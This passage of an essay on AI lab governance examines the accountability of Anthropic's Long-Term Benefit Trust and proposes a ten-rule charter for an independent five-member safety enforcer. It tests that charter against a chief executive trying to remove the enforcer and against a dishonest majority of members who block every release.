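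The practical harm may be small. Financial Express reported that most of the board is independent and that only independent directors sit on the audit and pay committees. The trust also makes the final choice for its own four seats. But if part-time trustees rely on the nominating committee for candidates, management could influence those seats too. Anthropic could stop using the exemption, and the founders would apparently lose little control.

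The directors the trust elects can also have interests in the company that its trustees may not have. One of these directors is Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director. A charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, though it made no commitment. He couldn't spend any gains on himself, but causes he cares about would benefit if the price rose.

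The trustees could become unaccountable in a different way. Their trust agreement is not public, as loops pointed out, and Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) called the trust opaque. Morley and colleagues wrote that the agreement lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Neither represents the public, and because the trust is not a charity, an attorney general's usual powers over charities probably don't cover it. If the trustees neglected safety, the people with the clearest right to sue them would include those who profited from it.

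Bad trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit noted, and have to act through the directors they elect. This somewhat limits the damage they could do, but they could still fill a majority of the board with friends.

### Correction that does not return control to the lab

| Remedy | What it handles best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by a court | Proven misconduct, neglect or incompetence | Slow, and someone has to bring the case |
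| Suits by an attorney general | Misuse of money, or disregard of the mission | Political motives and few technical staff |
| Outside appointers | A body that would otherwise choose people like itself | Appointers may reward their friends |
| Scheduled review | Rules that have stopped working | The lab knows when to lobby the reviewers |
| Delayed supermajority override | A failure that nobody else will fix | A patient lab can use it too |
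| Power to block but not direct | Enforcers who want to run the company | Blocking can still do a lot of harm |

The first three remedies change who holds the post. A court works best when it can suspend a member whose continued service would do serious damage. Fried and Reiter doubt that attorneys general have the will, the means or the political influence to oversee OpenAI effectively. California's lawsuit suggests that they have the will, at least against a lab, but it would be much stranger for an attorney general to sue an enforcer for being too strict.

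When outsiders appoint the overseers, it helps to divide the appointments among several organizations. If one office fills all five seats, its bias or capture spreads to the whole body. A lab would have to win over three organizations to get a majority if five of them filled one seat each.

A scheduled review needs a rule for what happens if the reviewers don't finish. Delay benefits the lab if the enforcer's powers lapse, and benefits a bad enforcer if they continue. Letting the powers continue is probably safer, provided other remedies remain available in the meantime. The reviewers should also have no say over pending decisions, or the lab could treat the review as an appeal.

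An override that lets stockholders change or remove the enforcer gives the lab much less control if it takes effect only after a long delay. Suppose an enforcer blocks a model that would earn the lab $500 million a month for the six months before a competitor catches up. An immediate override could be worth up to $3 billion to the lab, but one that takes a year would come too late to earn any of it. The lab might still use the override to prevent delays to future models, but it would have to argue for a year that the enforcer was a lasting problem.

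A supermajority requirement can be easier to meet than its size suggests when management controls many of the votes. Under an 80% requirement at Anthropic, the founders' 61% would leave them needing only about 48% of the remaining votes. A better rule would exclude every vote that management controls and require 80% of the rest.

An enforcer that can only block decisions can't choose suppliers, set research priorities or hand contracts to its friends. That limit would have prevented the dispute at Ben & Jerry's from starting as it did, because the directors there announced a policy of their own. Such an enforcer could still demand favors in return for its consent, for example by holding up a release until the lab funded a member's university center. It therefore needs strict conflict-of-interest rules as much as the lab does.

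### A set of rules for five members

The following rules are for an invented lab and use all six safeguards. The numbers are reasonable choices, but no special evidence supports them.

1. Five members serve single five-year terms, one ending each year. A replacement serves only the rest of the term and cannot serve again.
2. Five outside organizations fill one seat each, and none of them may take money from the lab. If a seat stays empty for 60 days, the other members fill it.
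3. Only a court can remove a member, for misconduct, neglect or inability to do the work. The attorney general or two other members may start the case. The member stays in office during it unless the court orders a suspension.
4. Each year the lab pays the budget for the fifth year ahead into a trust, and it cannot take the money back. The enforcer hires its own staff and lawyers.
5. The lab may not release a major model, or put it into wide internal use, until the enforcer has had all the information it asked for and 30 days to study it. The enforcer can block these steps but cannot direct the lab's other business.
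6. Any member can hold a model for two weeks, at most twice a year. Three members can extend a hold to 90 days. It then ends unless a panel of three outside experts finds the enforcer's reasons reasonable. The attorney general draws the panel by lot from a list that the five appointing organizations maintain.
7. The enforcer writes reasons for every approval, hold and extension. It sends them to the attorney general at once, publishes a short notice, and releases the text after a year.
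8. The enforcer publishes a yearly report on its votes, its spending, its members' outside interests and every request the lab refused. The lab cannot edit it. Outside assessors send their findings directly to both the enforcer and the attorney general.
9. Members and staff may not own shares in any AI lab, or take money or a job from one until two years after they leave.
10. The rules bind any company that takes over the lab's models. To change them, stockholders must vote twice, a year apart, with 80% of the votes that management does not control in favor each time. A court must then approve the change after hearing from the attorney general.

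### A chief executive who wants the enforcer gone

Suppose the enforcer has just blocked a model, and the chief executive wants the enforcer out of the way before a competitor catches up in six months. The executive can't withhold renewals, because there are none, and only a court can remove a member. Cutting off payments would have no effect for about four years. Withholding information would backfire, because the 30-day period doesn't begin until the enforcer has the information it requested. Moving the model to a new company wouldn't help either, because the rules would still apply to it.

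The chief executive could try to change the rules, but the two votes alone would take a year, so Rule 10 determines whether the enforcer survives. Rule 6 determines what happens to the model, because the quickest lawful way to release it is to convince the expert panel that the hold is unreasonable. The panel would rule after about three months, and winning would require an argument about safety.

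Three of the chief executive's options remain largely open. The first is to break the rules and release the model anyway. Even a court that acted within days might be too late, so someone also needs the technical means to stop a release, such as a second key for the model's files that only the enforcer holds.

The chief executive could also leave and the staff could follow, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. The company's internal rules would still cover its old models, but they could not bind a new company started by the former employees who know how to build the next ones. Only a law that covered every large developer would solve this.

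The slowest option is to befriend the five organizations that choose members. With one seat opening each year, the lab would need two to three years to get a friendly majority. Rule 2 bars the lab from paying these organizations, but their leaders could still come to admire the lab for its success.

### An enforcer that blocks everything

Now suppose a member wants to help a rival lab and invents safety concerns about every model. Acting alone, this member can delay releases by a total of at most four weeks a year, because rule 6 allows only two holds and the other members won't extend them. Without the yearly limit, the member could have delayed six releases by a total of twelve weeks.

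A dishonest majority of three could do far more. It could hold each model for 90 days, so a lab with four major releases a year might have a model on hold almost all the time. The panel would end each hold that lacked good reasons, without anyone having to prove why the members had imposed it. That makes the panel more useful in the short run than a court, which would need evidence of misconduct or neglect to remove anyone. If emails showed a deal with the rival, rule 3 would allow removal and perhaps an immediate suspension.

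If no such evidence turned up, the problem would still end as the members' terms expired. In the worst case, the two honest members would leave first, and the dishonest ones would keep their majority for up to three years, assuming the outside organizations replaced the honest members with honest people. During those years the lab would lose up to 90 days on each model, which is a serious delay but much less harmful than a permanent veto.

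The weak point is the panel's test of what is "reasonable". Let $q$ be the chance that a model causes a disaster, $H$ the harm if it does, and $D$ the cost of delaying it. If a delay would prevent the disaster, the enforcer should block the model whenever

$$qH > D.$$

If the disaster would be 50 times as bad as the delay, blocking a new model is right at any risk above 2%. A panel that required proof that disaster was probable would therefore overturn nearly every justified hold. But if the panel accepted any plausible claim of a 2% risk, it would uphold nearly every hold, including those that a clever and dishonest enforcer based on invented risks, because almost nobody can show that a new model's risk is below 2%.

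A sensible compromise would be to require stronger justification from the enforcer the longer it holds back a model. A suspicion could justify the first two weeks, a specific way the model might cause harm could justify 90 days, and a longer hold would need test results or a convincing explanation of why no test could settle the question. This would catch some invented concerns, but it would also allow the release of a model whose real danger nobody had yet learned to measure.

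The panel and the enforcer would also come from the same small field. If most experts were too relaxed about a danger, or too afraid of it, the members, the assessors and the panel would probably share the mistake. The rules would work as written without correcting it, and the attorney general would find no misconduct.
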